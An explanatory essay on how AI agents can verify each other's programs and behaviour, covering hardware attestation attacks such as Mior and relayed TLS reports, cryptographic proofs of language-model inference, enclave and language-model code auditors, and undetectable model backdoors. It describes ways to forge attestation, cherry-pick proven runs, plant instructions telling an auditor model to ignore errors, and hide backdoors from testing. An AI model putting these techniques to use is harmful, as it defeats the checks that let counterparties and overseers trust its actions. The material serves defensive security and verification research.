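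Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, needs no device on the memory bus. The ETH Zurich team that developed it calls it software-only (*Mior*, 2026), which slightly understates what the attack requires. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker must control the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines), the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. But an operator who runs AI models on an AMD server probably controls all three already.

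When the server starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. The ETH team diverted some of these writes to the graphics card. The security processor apparently reads the values back to check them, and the card returned matching values. Start-up finished without errors, although part of the real table was still blank. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, a page on the wider family of attacks, the attack works because the security processor relies on the chip's internal connections to deliver its writes to the right place, but untrusted software can configure those connections.

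The team ran two tests. In one, they read and changed the memory of a protected virtual machine. All 1,000 attempts succeeded on a single chip, an EPYC 9135, so the true success rate on that setup is very likely above 99.7%. In the other, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless program. The 1,000 attempts did not include this forgery, but it exploits the same blank table. The team thinks two earlier generations of AMD chips may also be vulnerable, but could not test them.

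To fix the flaw behind Mior, AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers an update for the rest of the platform in December. An earlier attack, Fabricked (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), also misdirected the security processor's writes and forged reports. Mior exploits a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not cover.

The operator installs these updates, and a dishonest operator has an incentive to keep the old firmware. AMD ties its report-signing keys to the firmware version, so B can refuse reports from versions it knows to be flawed. But B will then also reject honest agents whose server makers haven't delivered the update yet.

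Skyfall, which another team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, lets a hostile hypervisor read data that a protected virtual machine leaves behind in the processor, but it does not forge attestation reports. The researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered the machine to pause at a convenient moment, but they say a real attacker could manage without that change. AMD issued microcode for it, also dated 12 August. Like the theft of keys from AMD machines in TEE.fail, such a leak matters to B mainly if the operator obtains the key to the connection.

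### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A's operator can also cheat with an accurate report, by forwarding B's random number to an honest agent on an uncompromised machine elsewhere and giving B that agent's report. B then checks one machine while talking to another, as in Parno's example of malware that forwards a user's queries.

The normal procedure tries to prevent this by putting session data into the signed report. When the connection uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, engineers call the combination attested TLS. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined designs that produce the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. They tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection:

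- the random number that the client sends as part of TLS
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation
- a value computed from the client's opening message
- the server's public key
- three combinations of these values

They modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found that an attacker could relay reports under every one. The attacker does not need physical access to the honest machine.

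A random number doesn't identify a connection, since anyone in the middle can pass it on. Binding the report to the server's public key is a better defence, and the handshake in the previous section depends on it. Sardar (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that this defence works only while nobody outside the attested agent has the matching private key. An operator might have supplied that key when the agent started, or a bug might have leaked it. Sardar's diagram of the attack shows an adversary between a verifier and a "genuine AI agent", and the analysis uses agents as its example throughout.

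According to Sardar, these designs are vulnerable because they tie the report to a party whose identity the client has not yet confirmed. TLS derives its keys in stages, and the key that protects the actual conversation comes last, so a report made during the handshake is too early to be bound to it. Sardar and colleagues therefore recommend requesting the report after the connection is established, and Sardar knows of no attacks on that approach. This approach also lets B repeat the check before each new deal.

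Other researchers still hope to attest during the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which binds the report to the temporary public key that the server creates for each connection. TLSLatch issues a report only if it can trace that key to a live connection inside the protected machine. Sardar and colleagues argue against a different proposal on the grounds that a binding without a shared secret can't stop a relay. TLSLatch's binding also uses only public data, so its security depends on how reliably it traces the key's origin.

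Developers responded much more actively than they had to TEE.fail. The makers of Cocos AI were warned privately in October 2025 and acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026. The flaw was added to the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities in March. The developers of an affected internet standard withdrew their draft in July, and in September Privasys changed two of its software libraries to perform attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still list Meta's system as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies it as Private Processing, which Meta built for WhatsApp. Trail of Bits had reviewed that system's security without finding the relay attack.

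Sardar and colleagues note that this flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than Fabricked at 5.9, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has no score, surely because the vendors chose to exclude physical attacks rather than because they judged stolen signing keys to be harmless. The formal proofs are better evidence, but their model covers only connections in which the server alone proves its identity. Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other arrangements, such as two agents that attest to each other.

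A related weakness affects agents that run as many identical copies. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), analyses diversion attacks, in which someone redirects B's connection from one machine to another that runs the same program. Both machines have the same measurements, so the report can't reveal the switch. This may not matter to B if both machines are sound, but it does if one is in a data centre and the other is on a workbench with an interposer attached.

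### When the operator is the attacker

The chip makers hold that a customer must trust whoever houses the machine. AMD said the same in an earlier bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about another attack on server memory. This is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly fears a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator at a keyboard. A large provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. Protecting against physical attack also limits how much memory a chip can protect. Intel's older chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but, according to Chuang and colleagues, supported only 512 MB of protected memory. That is too little to hold a large language model's weights, whereas the server version supports 1 TB.

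Chuang and colleagues reply that many people use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid report, wherever it is. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month, relied on TDX to keep its operators honest. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of its users without being caught.

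Agents that deal with strangers are in BuilderNet's position, since A's operator may own the server and gains directly if B is deceived. Even when A runs in a commercial data centre, people such as technicians, contractors, shipping handlers and law enforcement could get brief access to the hardware, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues.

The vendors' replies therefore differ by the type of access an attack requires, not by the harm it causes. DDRop and Mior both produce valid reports with false measurements. Mior's developers stress that they stayed within AMD's threat model, which already treats the BIOS as untrusted, and AMD wrote a fix. B can't tell from a report which type of access A's operator had.

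### One key, many false machines

The forgeries differ in how far a single success reaches, and so in what B can do about them.

| Attack | What one success gives A's operator | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | False reports for any number of machines that don't exist | Revoking the stolen key |
| DDRop | False measurements on the server that contains the device | Rejecting that server, until the operator moves the device to another |
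| Mior | False measurements on one AMD server | Rejecting reports from unfixed firmware |
| Relay | The use of reports from an honest agent, while that agent is running | Attesting after the handshake |

A stolen key can quickly make a valid report weaker evidence that an agent is honest. Suppose a marketplace has 100 honest agents, each on its own machine, and one dishonest operator who uses an extracted key to sign valid reports for 200 false agents that always defect. Only one valid report in three now comes from an honest agent, even though 100 of the 101 real machines are honest. B averages about 0.67 by cooperating with a random agent that has a valid report, less than the 1 it gets by defecting. B should stop cooperating once the operator adds more than 100 false agents.

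Forgery is also more profitable when revocation is slow. Suppose each deception gains the operator 30 cents, the average size of a trade in the bot marketplace mentioned at the start. Ignoring labour and server costs, a $1,000 interposer then pays for itself after about 3,300 trades, which 100 false agents making ten trades a day each would complete in a little over three days. Revocation within three days would make the scheme unprofitable. A single $10,000 deal would cover the equipment at once, so revocation afterwards would protect only later victims.

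The vendor can't revoke anything until someone notices that a key has been stolen. A forged report verifies just as an honest one does, and the UpToDate rating shows that a machine has the latest patches, not that its key is still secret. The researchers announced what they had done, which a thief would not do. Sakurai adds that even after someone reports a compromised machine, the vendor may take time to act.

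The vendor's certificate links each signing key to the identifier of a particular chip, so all 200 false agents would appear to B to run on the same chip. B could therefore limit how many agents it accepts per chip. It would need to share records with other agents, since it might deal with only one or two of the 200. The limit would also have to allow for honest servers that host many virtual machines.

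Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, uses the same identifier to establish who manages a machine. An organisation such as a cloud provider or a bank signs a certificate for the identifier of each chip in its buildings. B verifies A's attestation report as usual, then checks that a trusted organisation has certified the chip named in it. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage fails this check because no trusted organisation has certified the server's chip. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

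Several alternatives do a similar job. AMD can issue cloud providers a special signing key that identifies them, and Intel lets owners certify their SGX and TDX machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Its members carry out inspections and decide on each new entry by majority vote. This is slower and more expensive, but B doesn't have to rely on any single organisation's word.

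Sakurai argues that such certificates would also stop relays, because stealing an enclave's private key requires a physical attack. The argument holds only if keys never leak through software bugs, as Sakurai assumes, but Sardar's analysis explicitly allows for such leaks. An operator with a leaked key could relay a properly certified machine's report, and the chip identifier would match.

All these schemes make B depend on the physical security of whoever signs A's certificate. The signer can't be A's operator, who could certify a machine with an interposer in it. The same requirement applies to B's certificate. Suppose A runs in a data centre that B trusts, while B runs on a server in its owner's office. B has fairly good evidence about A, but A has little reason to believe B's report, even if B's owner has never opened the case. If A defects for that reason, B should defect as well, and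 both get 1. B's owner can solve this by renting a machine in the same data centre, and both agents then depend on the company that runs the building.

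## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was run correctly

Attestation can fail when A's operator tampers with the machine that produces the report. A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't depend on A's hardware. A commits to a program, runs it on an input, and sends B the output with a proof that this program and this input produce it. B checks the proof on its own machine. If the proof system is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a valid proof of a false output, even if A's machine is infected with malware.

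Cryptographers call a proof of correct computation succinct if it is short and takes little computation to check. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the secret data behind it, such as A's weights. A succinct proof shows what a program output on one input, so it supports claims about that run but is little evidence of how the program behaves in general, whereas FairBot's proofs concern what a program would do against a given opponent.

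### One layer, step by step

Suppose A's decision procedure is a neural network with one layer. Its inputs are the number of times B cooperated and defected in past deals, here 3 and 1. The layer multiplies them by four weights:

z₁ = 2·3 + (−1)·1 = 5

z₂ = (−4)·3 + 5·1 = −7

A function called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with 0, which leaves 5 and 0. These are the scores for cooperating and defecting, so A cooperates.

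A begins by publishing a commitment to the weights, a short string that it can't later match with different weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent system for language models that does this with hashes. The system encodes the weights with an error-correcting code that doubles their length, so that the encodings of two different sets of weights differ in more than half of their positions. It then hashes the positions in groups, and hashes those hashes, until one hash remains. B can test random positions against that last hash and will almost certainly notice a substitution.

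The next step is to translate the program into a circuit, which is a set of equations that use only addition and multiplication. The two lines above already have this form, but ReLU doesn't. The circuit therefore includes a table of permitted input-output pairs for ReLU, such as (5, 5) and (−7, 0), and A has to show that every pair it used is in the table.

A then runs the program and commits to all the intermediate values. Checking each equation separately would take B about as long as running the network, so B picks a random number r and checks one combination of them:

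z₁ + r·z₂ = (2 − 4r)·3 + (−1 + 5r)·1

If r is 10, both sides equal −65. If A had falsely claimed that z₂ was 6 in order to defect, the left side would be 65 and the check would fail. A false pair of values can pass for at most one r. If 1,000 equations were combined using powers of r, a false claim could pass for at most 999 values of r. Sable draws numbers like r from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

A must commit before it learns r. If it knew that r would be 10, it could claim z₁ = −125 and z₂ = 6, which also give −65. In practice A computes r by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know r until they are fixed. B then doesn't need to take part, and anyone can check the proof later.

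The right side of the equation contains the numbers 2 − 4r and −1 + 5r, which depend on weights that B may not have. A supplies these numbers and proves that they match the commitment. In a deeper network, each layer's input is the previous layer's output. A claim about the last layer therefore becomes a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the prompt, which B can compare with the one it sent.

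The circuit also has to limit the range of its values to prevent a subtler kind of cheating. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 101, −7 and 94 are the same number. If the circuit doesn't require z₂ to lie between −50 and 50, A can enter 94 instead of −7. ReLU leaves 94 unchanged, and defecting wins 94 to 5. Every equation still holds, so A has a valid proof of a wrong output. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and some sums inside a language model reach 2³⁰, so Solberg had to prove limits on every quantity in the circuit.

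### What a proof costs for a language model

In *VET Your Agent* (December 2025), Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 100 to 10,000 times the original computation and considered them practical only for small models. The proofs are still slow to produce on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 2.36 seconds to check it.

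Sable, from November 2026, is a considerable improvement. On one graphics processor, it proved the computation for 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Across its tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of that length. That is too much for a routine 30-cent trade, since it is about a fifth of the trade's value, but trivial for a $10,000 deal.

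Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each, so a full batch takes roughly 220 seconds. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the window. If that token is "defect", B knows that the model chose it after the preceding text. But A's operator could have written that text, including a line such as "I have decided to defect", and the model would only have completed it. Sable's proof covers every token the model generated and the point where it stopped.

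Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. An operator whose agents made 1,000 trades a day would reach that number in 20 days. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids that limit by masking the weights with new random numbers in every proof. Its work also grows only with the weights a request uses.

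A can make the proofs smaller by proving each part of the network separately. In *NanoZK* (2026), each part's proof is about 3.6 KB, but the tests only go up to the width of the smallest GPT-2. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, A commits to all the values inside the network but opens only those along a sampled path. B can check these in about 12 milliseconds but may miss a deviation elsewhere.

The proofs also involve changing the model slightly. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the calculations, so Sable replaces the model with an integer-only version. On a standard text, the most likely next token was the same in both versions at 86.3% of positions. If the differences were independent, only about 5% of 20-token replies would match throughout. On general knowledge and arithmetic tests, the integer versions of two other models scored within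 1.7 points of the originals, so the quality is similar. But B has to study the integer version to predict A's move, because tests of the original are evidence about a slightly different program.

With an open model, B can compute the commitment from the published weights and confirm that it matches the model B studied. If A keeps its weights secret, a zero-knowledge proof shows that A is still running the same hidden program, but B must rely on someone else's account of how that program behaves.

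### Running the program again

B could instead run A's program on the same input and compare the outputs. By Solberg's figures, the 32-billion-parameter model takes about two seconds on a graphics processor to compute the 4,096 tokens. If only B wants to check the output, running the model twice takes far less computation than producing a proof. A proof is worthwhile when dozens of parties want to check the same output, when B lacks a suitable processor, or when A won't reveal its weights.

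Honest re-runs don't always match, because of the same rounding differences. If one token changes, every later one may change too. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how reproducible their outputs were. For the less reproducible models, a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. A method called TOPLOC tolerates small differences by comparing fingerprints of the values inside the network, but B still needs the weights.

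B may also decide to re-run only a sample of A's decisions. If A deviates from its program in a fraction ε of them and every re-run of such a decision reveals it, A passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Zhou turns this into a limit on undetected deviation:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

Here α is the risk of error that B accepts. With α = 0.05 and 100 successful checks, B can conclude that A deviates in fewer than 3% of its decisions. This is reassuring for many small trades of equal value. But an operator that cheats only on the largest of 1,000 deals would pass 100 random checks 90% of the time.

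Other parties can re-run A's computations. A committee can repeat every one, which multiplies the total computation by the number of members and requires most of them to be honest. In an optimistic scheme, everyone accepts A's output unless a challenger re-runs the computation and objects. This adds almost no computation when nobody objects, but it requires at least one attentive challenger. If an objection can come after B has paid, A must also have a deposit to lose.

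### An agent that calls someone else's model

Many agents consist of a small program on the operator's server that sends prompts to a model company. The operator doesn't have the weights, so it can't prove the computation or let B repeat it. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for this case. It is meant to authenticate the agent's outputs even if its host, the party running the small program, is dishonest. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

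Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model, its tools and a method for verifying each. The hash of the document is the agent's identity, so replacing the model or a tool creates a new identity. The document also specifies how the host turns the agent's text into requests and extracts answers from the replies. When the agent acts, the host supplies a trace of these exchanges with a proof for each one. B checks every proof and then confirms that the exchanges are consistent with one another.

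An ordinary record of an encrypted web connection wouldn't convince B. The two ends of a TLS connection share the same keys, so the host could write the model company's reply itself. A web proof prevents this by splitting the host's side of the connection with a third party called a notary:

1. The host and the notary open the connection together. Each has only part of the keys, so neither can complete it alone.
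2. The host sends the prompt and reads the reply. The notary helps with the encryption but never sees the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host shows B the relevant parts, and can keep passwords and private prompts hidden.

The model company doesn't have to change anything. But B has to trust the notary, because a host that colluded with the notary, or stole its signing key, could forge any reply. Several organisations could share the role, or the notary could run in a TEE. If only B needs convincing, B could act as the notary. B also has to trust the model company, because a web proof shows that the company's server answered a request for a particular model, but not which weights it used.

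A proxy is simpler. It is a program in a TEE that relays all traffic and signs a record of it. B relies on the chip maker, the proxy's code and the server at the other end. The proxy handles everything unencrypted, so if someone breaks the TEE's secrecy, A's passwords and prompts leak. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend proxies for public data such as prices, and web proofs for anything secret.

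They measured the time for one short message with five models. Web proofs appear twice because they slow down as a conversation grows.

| Model | Direct | Proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
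| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead of web proofs as typically below three times a direct call. This roughly matches the average over a 32-message conversation with Claude Haiku, but by the last message four of the five models exceed that threefold figure. The delay grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and the notary must process all of it. Summarising older messages would reduce the delay. Model size hardly affects the overhead, which is the main advantage of web proofs over proving the computation itself.

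They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches prices and forecasts through a proxy and uses web proofs when it asks Claude Haiku for decisions. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average, or 4.2 seconds when requests to the model also went through a proxy. According to their composition theorem, the combined trace is secure only against attackers that all of its proof methods can resist. Anyone who relies on VeriTrade's trace therefore depends on the notary, the TEE's maker, the model company and the two data services.

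### Inputs and actions outside the proof

A can prove that it ran a computation correctly even if the input was false. In the one-layer example, A's operator could enter 0 past cooperations and 4 defections instead of B's real record of 3 and 1. The scores would then be 0 and 20, and the network would defect, but the proof would still be valid. B would notice if it can see the input and knows its own record, but it may not know the correct value of a market price or a third party's history. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity from data integrity, which means that the program fetched its data from the stated source, though that source may still be inaccurate.

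The operator can also choose which runs to show. Suppose A's program makes random choices and cooperates 90% of the time. The operator can run it until it defects, after ten attempts on average, and present only that run with a genuine proof. VET doesn't prevent this, nor does it stop the host from presenting an old output as new. Sable prevents the operator from choosing among repeated runs by deriving the random choices from a number that B supplies, so every repeat gives the same answer. The operator could still try different wordings of the prompt unless B fixes the wording too.

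Finally, a proof that program P gives output y doesn't show that P controls what the agent does. Suppose P outputs a decision to pay B, and A's operator sends B that decision with its proof. If the operator also has the key to A's account, it can empty the account before the payment goes through, and the proof will still be valid because it covers only P's computation.

B can close this gap for a particular action by ensuring that it can't happen without a proof. For example, A could put its money in a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that releases funds only when it receives a valid proof of P's decision. This protects the money in the contract, but it doesn't restrict A's other accounts or an undisclosed copy of A that B never deals with.

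Tools create a similar gap. Zhou describes a system, BAID, that ties an agent's identity to a commitment to its program. The agent can acquire a new tool, such as a web browser, while running without changing the program or the commitment. Zhou proposes adding a hash of the complete tool list to the agent's certificate and refusing access whenever the current list doesn't match. For closed-source tools, however, the hash covers only a public description, so the owner could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

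### Hard problems as a root of trust

B's own software also has to be correct. A circuit with a missing range check accepts wrong outputs, and so does a faulty verifier. Anthropic's researchers proved FlashProve's protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. This is a reasonable division of effort, but it leaves room for bugs like the one in the −7 and 94 example.

Some proof systems also depend on an honest setup. Groth16, a widely used system with very short proofs, relies on public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs that look exactly like honest ones. Projects usually have several participants generate the parameters jointly, so the parameters are safe if at least one participant deletes their share. Systems built from hashes, like Sable, don't need this setup.

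All of these systems assume that certain mathematical problems, such as finding two files with the same hash, are too hard to solve in practice. Sable's stated chance of accepting a false proof is 2⁻¹⁰³, but that calculation assumes its hash function is perfectly random. If someone found a serious flaw in the hash function, the figure would no longer apply.

In December 2026 this kind of assumption came into question for some widely used cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which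 are newer algorithms intended to withstand quantum computers. Both companies intend to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

They had informed the US government first. On 2 December the NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal cybersecurity bodies confirmed that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also asked other organisations to speed up their move.

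Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing these private findings with papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The joint statement says the two are unrelated. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, which leaves everyone else with only partial information.

B therefore can't tell from the public statements whether any attestation or proof system it uses is affected. But it has reason to treat hardness as a weaker root than the small error figures suggest. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and AI models can now make many more attempts. A's operator might also know of a weakness unknown to B.

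B could protect itself by requiring two proofs that depend on different mathematical problems. If each had an independent 2% chance of being broken, there would be a 0.04% chance of both being broken. A would have to generate both proofs, and the protection would be weaker if one new technique could break both.

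## Showing what a program will do, not only which program it is

Suppose A's attestation report and proofs of computation are all genuine, but B has never seen the program they identify. B then knows that A's moves come from a program with a particular hash, which settles the execution claim. B can't tell from the hash whether the program cooperates, so it needs separate evidence for the behaviour claim, which could be a proof, an auditor's verdict or a series of tests. B could also accept less assurance and limit what A's program can do.

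### Why no tool works for every program

Ideally, B would have a tool that correctly determines whether any given program will cooperate, but in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such tool can exist. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

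No algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will cooperate. Given any program Q, we can build an agent that runs Q, ignores the result and then cooperates. This agent cooperates exactly when Q finishes, so a tool that could tell whether any agent cooperates could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Despite the theorem, B can use a tool that answers "unknown" for difficult programs, and refuse to deal with any agent that gets this answer. The theorem doesn't apply to programs that always stop within a fixed time on inputs of limited length, such as a language model that writes at most 1,000 tokens. In principle, B could test such a model on every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so the real difficulty with language models is the amount of computation.

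A's developer can also write a program that is easy to analyse, as FairBot's proofs require of its opponents.

### Programs that come with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code in 1996 so that an operating system could safely run code from strangers. The receiver publishes a policy that programs must satisfy. The producer sends a program with a proof that it satisfies the policy. The producer has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the receiver only has to check it.

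Suppose A manages a joint budget, and B wants to be sure that A never spends more than 100. A language model proposes the payments, but only a short wrapper program can make them:

```
spent = 0
for each amount the model proposes:
    if amount >= 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
        pay(amount)
        spent = spent + amount
```

B's software reads the wrapper and works out what the proof must show. The total must be at most 100 at the start, and if it is at most 100 before a proposal, it must still be at most 100 afterwards. A proves both. The total starts at 0. If a proposal passes the test, the new total is at most 100, and if it fails, the total doesn't change. This holds whatever the model proposes, so nobody has to analyse the model.

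If someone alters the program on its way to B, the proof will normally fail B's check. If it passes, the altered program also satisfies the policy. Because the method works on machine code, B doesn't have to trust A's developer or compiler. Necula and Lee tested it on small programs that sort network traffic. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then ran without further checks.

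B still relies on its own proof-checking software, the rules of logic, the processor and the policy. The policy is the easiest of these to get wrong. Without the condition `amount >= 0`, A could still prove that `spent` never exceeds 100, but the model could propose a payment of −50. If the bank ignored that payment and the wrapper reduced `spent` by 50, A could then pay out 150.

B also needs to see the program. Two proposals from 2004 use attestation to remove this need. In property-based attestation, which Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed, a third party examines a program and certifies that any program with the same hash has a certain property. A's machine then shows that it runs a certified program. A can update its software without B needing a new reference value, but B has to trust the certifier.

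In semantic remote attestation, by Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz, the hardware attests to a virtual machine that runs A's program. The virtual machine can inspect the program, monitor it as it runs and report its properties to B. B relies on the virtual machine to do this correctly.

### Auditors inside an enclave

If A won't show its source code to any outsider, an enclave can examine it instead. Liu, Antonino and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis*, describe a protocol for a software vendor and a customer, here A and B:

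1. A and B agree on an analysis tool, a compiler and a list of properties.
2. B starts an enclave on its own machine with all three inside. The enclave's measurement covers them all.
3. A checks the enclave's attestation report, then sends its executable and its source code. The source is encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The enclave checks the source against the properties. It also compiles the source and compares the result with A's executable.
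5. The enclave signs a certificate containing the hash of the source, the executable and the results.

If A then runs the executable on its own machine, B can compare its hash with A's attestation report.

Liu and colleagues let B host the enclave to show that even the host can't read A's source. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make the choice of host more important. If B hosts the enclave and can break into it, B can steal A's source. If A hosts it and can break in, A can forge the certificate. The two agents therefore have to decide which of them bears the risk, or find a host they both trust.

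In tests on 33 WebAssembly files, the analysis took 139% longer on average inside an AMD enclave. Some of this difference may come from the hardware, because the comparison machine had an Intel processor. The tests explored the programs' possible paths without looking for particular kinds of bugs, so they don't show how many bugs the method would find.

Liu and colleagues also warn that some analysis tools give different results on different runs. Suppose a tool examines a random part of a program's possible states and misses a violation 5% of the time. If A can submit the same program 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result. B should therefore start the analysis itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use a second enclave to check the analysis tool, but that enclave would need a trusted analysis tool of its own.

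#### Language models as auditors

Such tools need precisely stated properties, but B's questions are often vaguer, such as whether the code handles private data carelessly. Allen and colleagues describe audits in which a language model inside a TEE reads A's private code and scores it for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. The TEE ties the score to the hash of the code. When A later presents an attestation report with the same hash, B knows the score applies to the program A is running. A zero-knowledge proof about the code wouldn't show that A is running it, and such open-ended properties are hard to express as the equations the proof would need.

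In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a similar system in which B asks the questions. The auditor, a language-model agent in a TEE, reads A's files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With 40 questions and four possible answers, a session can reveal at most 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit key, but B could extract the whole key over seven sessions by asking a true-or-false question about each bit. A therefore has to limit the total number of questions, including those from parties who may be working with B.

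Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published computer science papers, asking about five properties the papers described. The system correctly distinguished matching code from code that didn't belong to the paper. This is encouraging, but a mismatched codebase is much easier to spot than a backdoor someone has tried to hide.

A dishonest A can also plant instructions in its own files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron thinks the system can't keep these out without making the audit worse, so the system relies on a record of the session instead. Both sides sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, so A can't later deny having shown it a file. But the detailed log is encrypted with A's key, and B can read it only if A cooperates, perhaps under a court order. The record may deter an established company but would hardly deter an anonymous agent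 that trades for a day and disappears.

The prototype can use an outside model for more demanding audits, and A supplies the access key for the model it prefers. B should insist on choosing the model, since A would otherwise choose the one that audits its own program. The auditor's code is also public so that both sides can inspect it, but this lets A run the audit privately on different versions of its program until one passes.

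Attestation can show B which auditor ran and which files it read, but B can't check the verdict without seeing the files, so the auditor's judgement is a new root of trust. Allen and colleagues list the reliability of such audits, especially against code written to pass them, as an open research question.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even an auditor who understands all of A's ordinary code may not know what A will do, because a language model's decisions depend mostly on its weights. In a short online post, Marcellino doubted that agents could feasibly prove things about each other if their "source code" is a neural network. Deliberate deception makes the problem harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that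 no efficient test will detect.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The trainer keeps a secret backdoor key. Anyone who has the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. To everyone else, the classifier looks like an honestly trained one. They gave two kinds of methods for building such a backdoor, which work under different conditions.

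| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester may do | Query the model | Read all the weights and training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What must be hard | Forging digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or about finding hidden patterns in random data |
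| Can others reuse the backdoor after seeing an example? | No | Yes |

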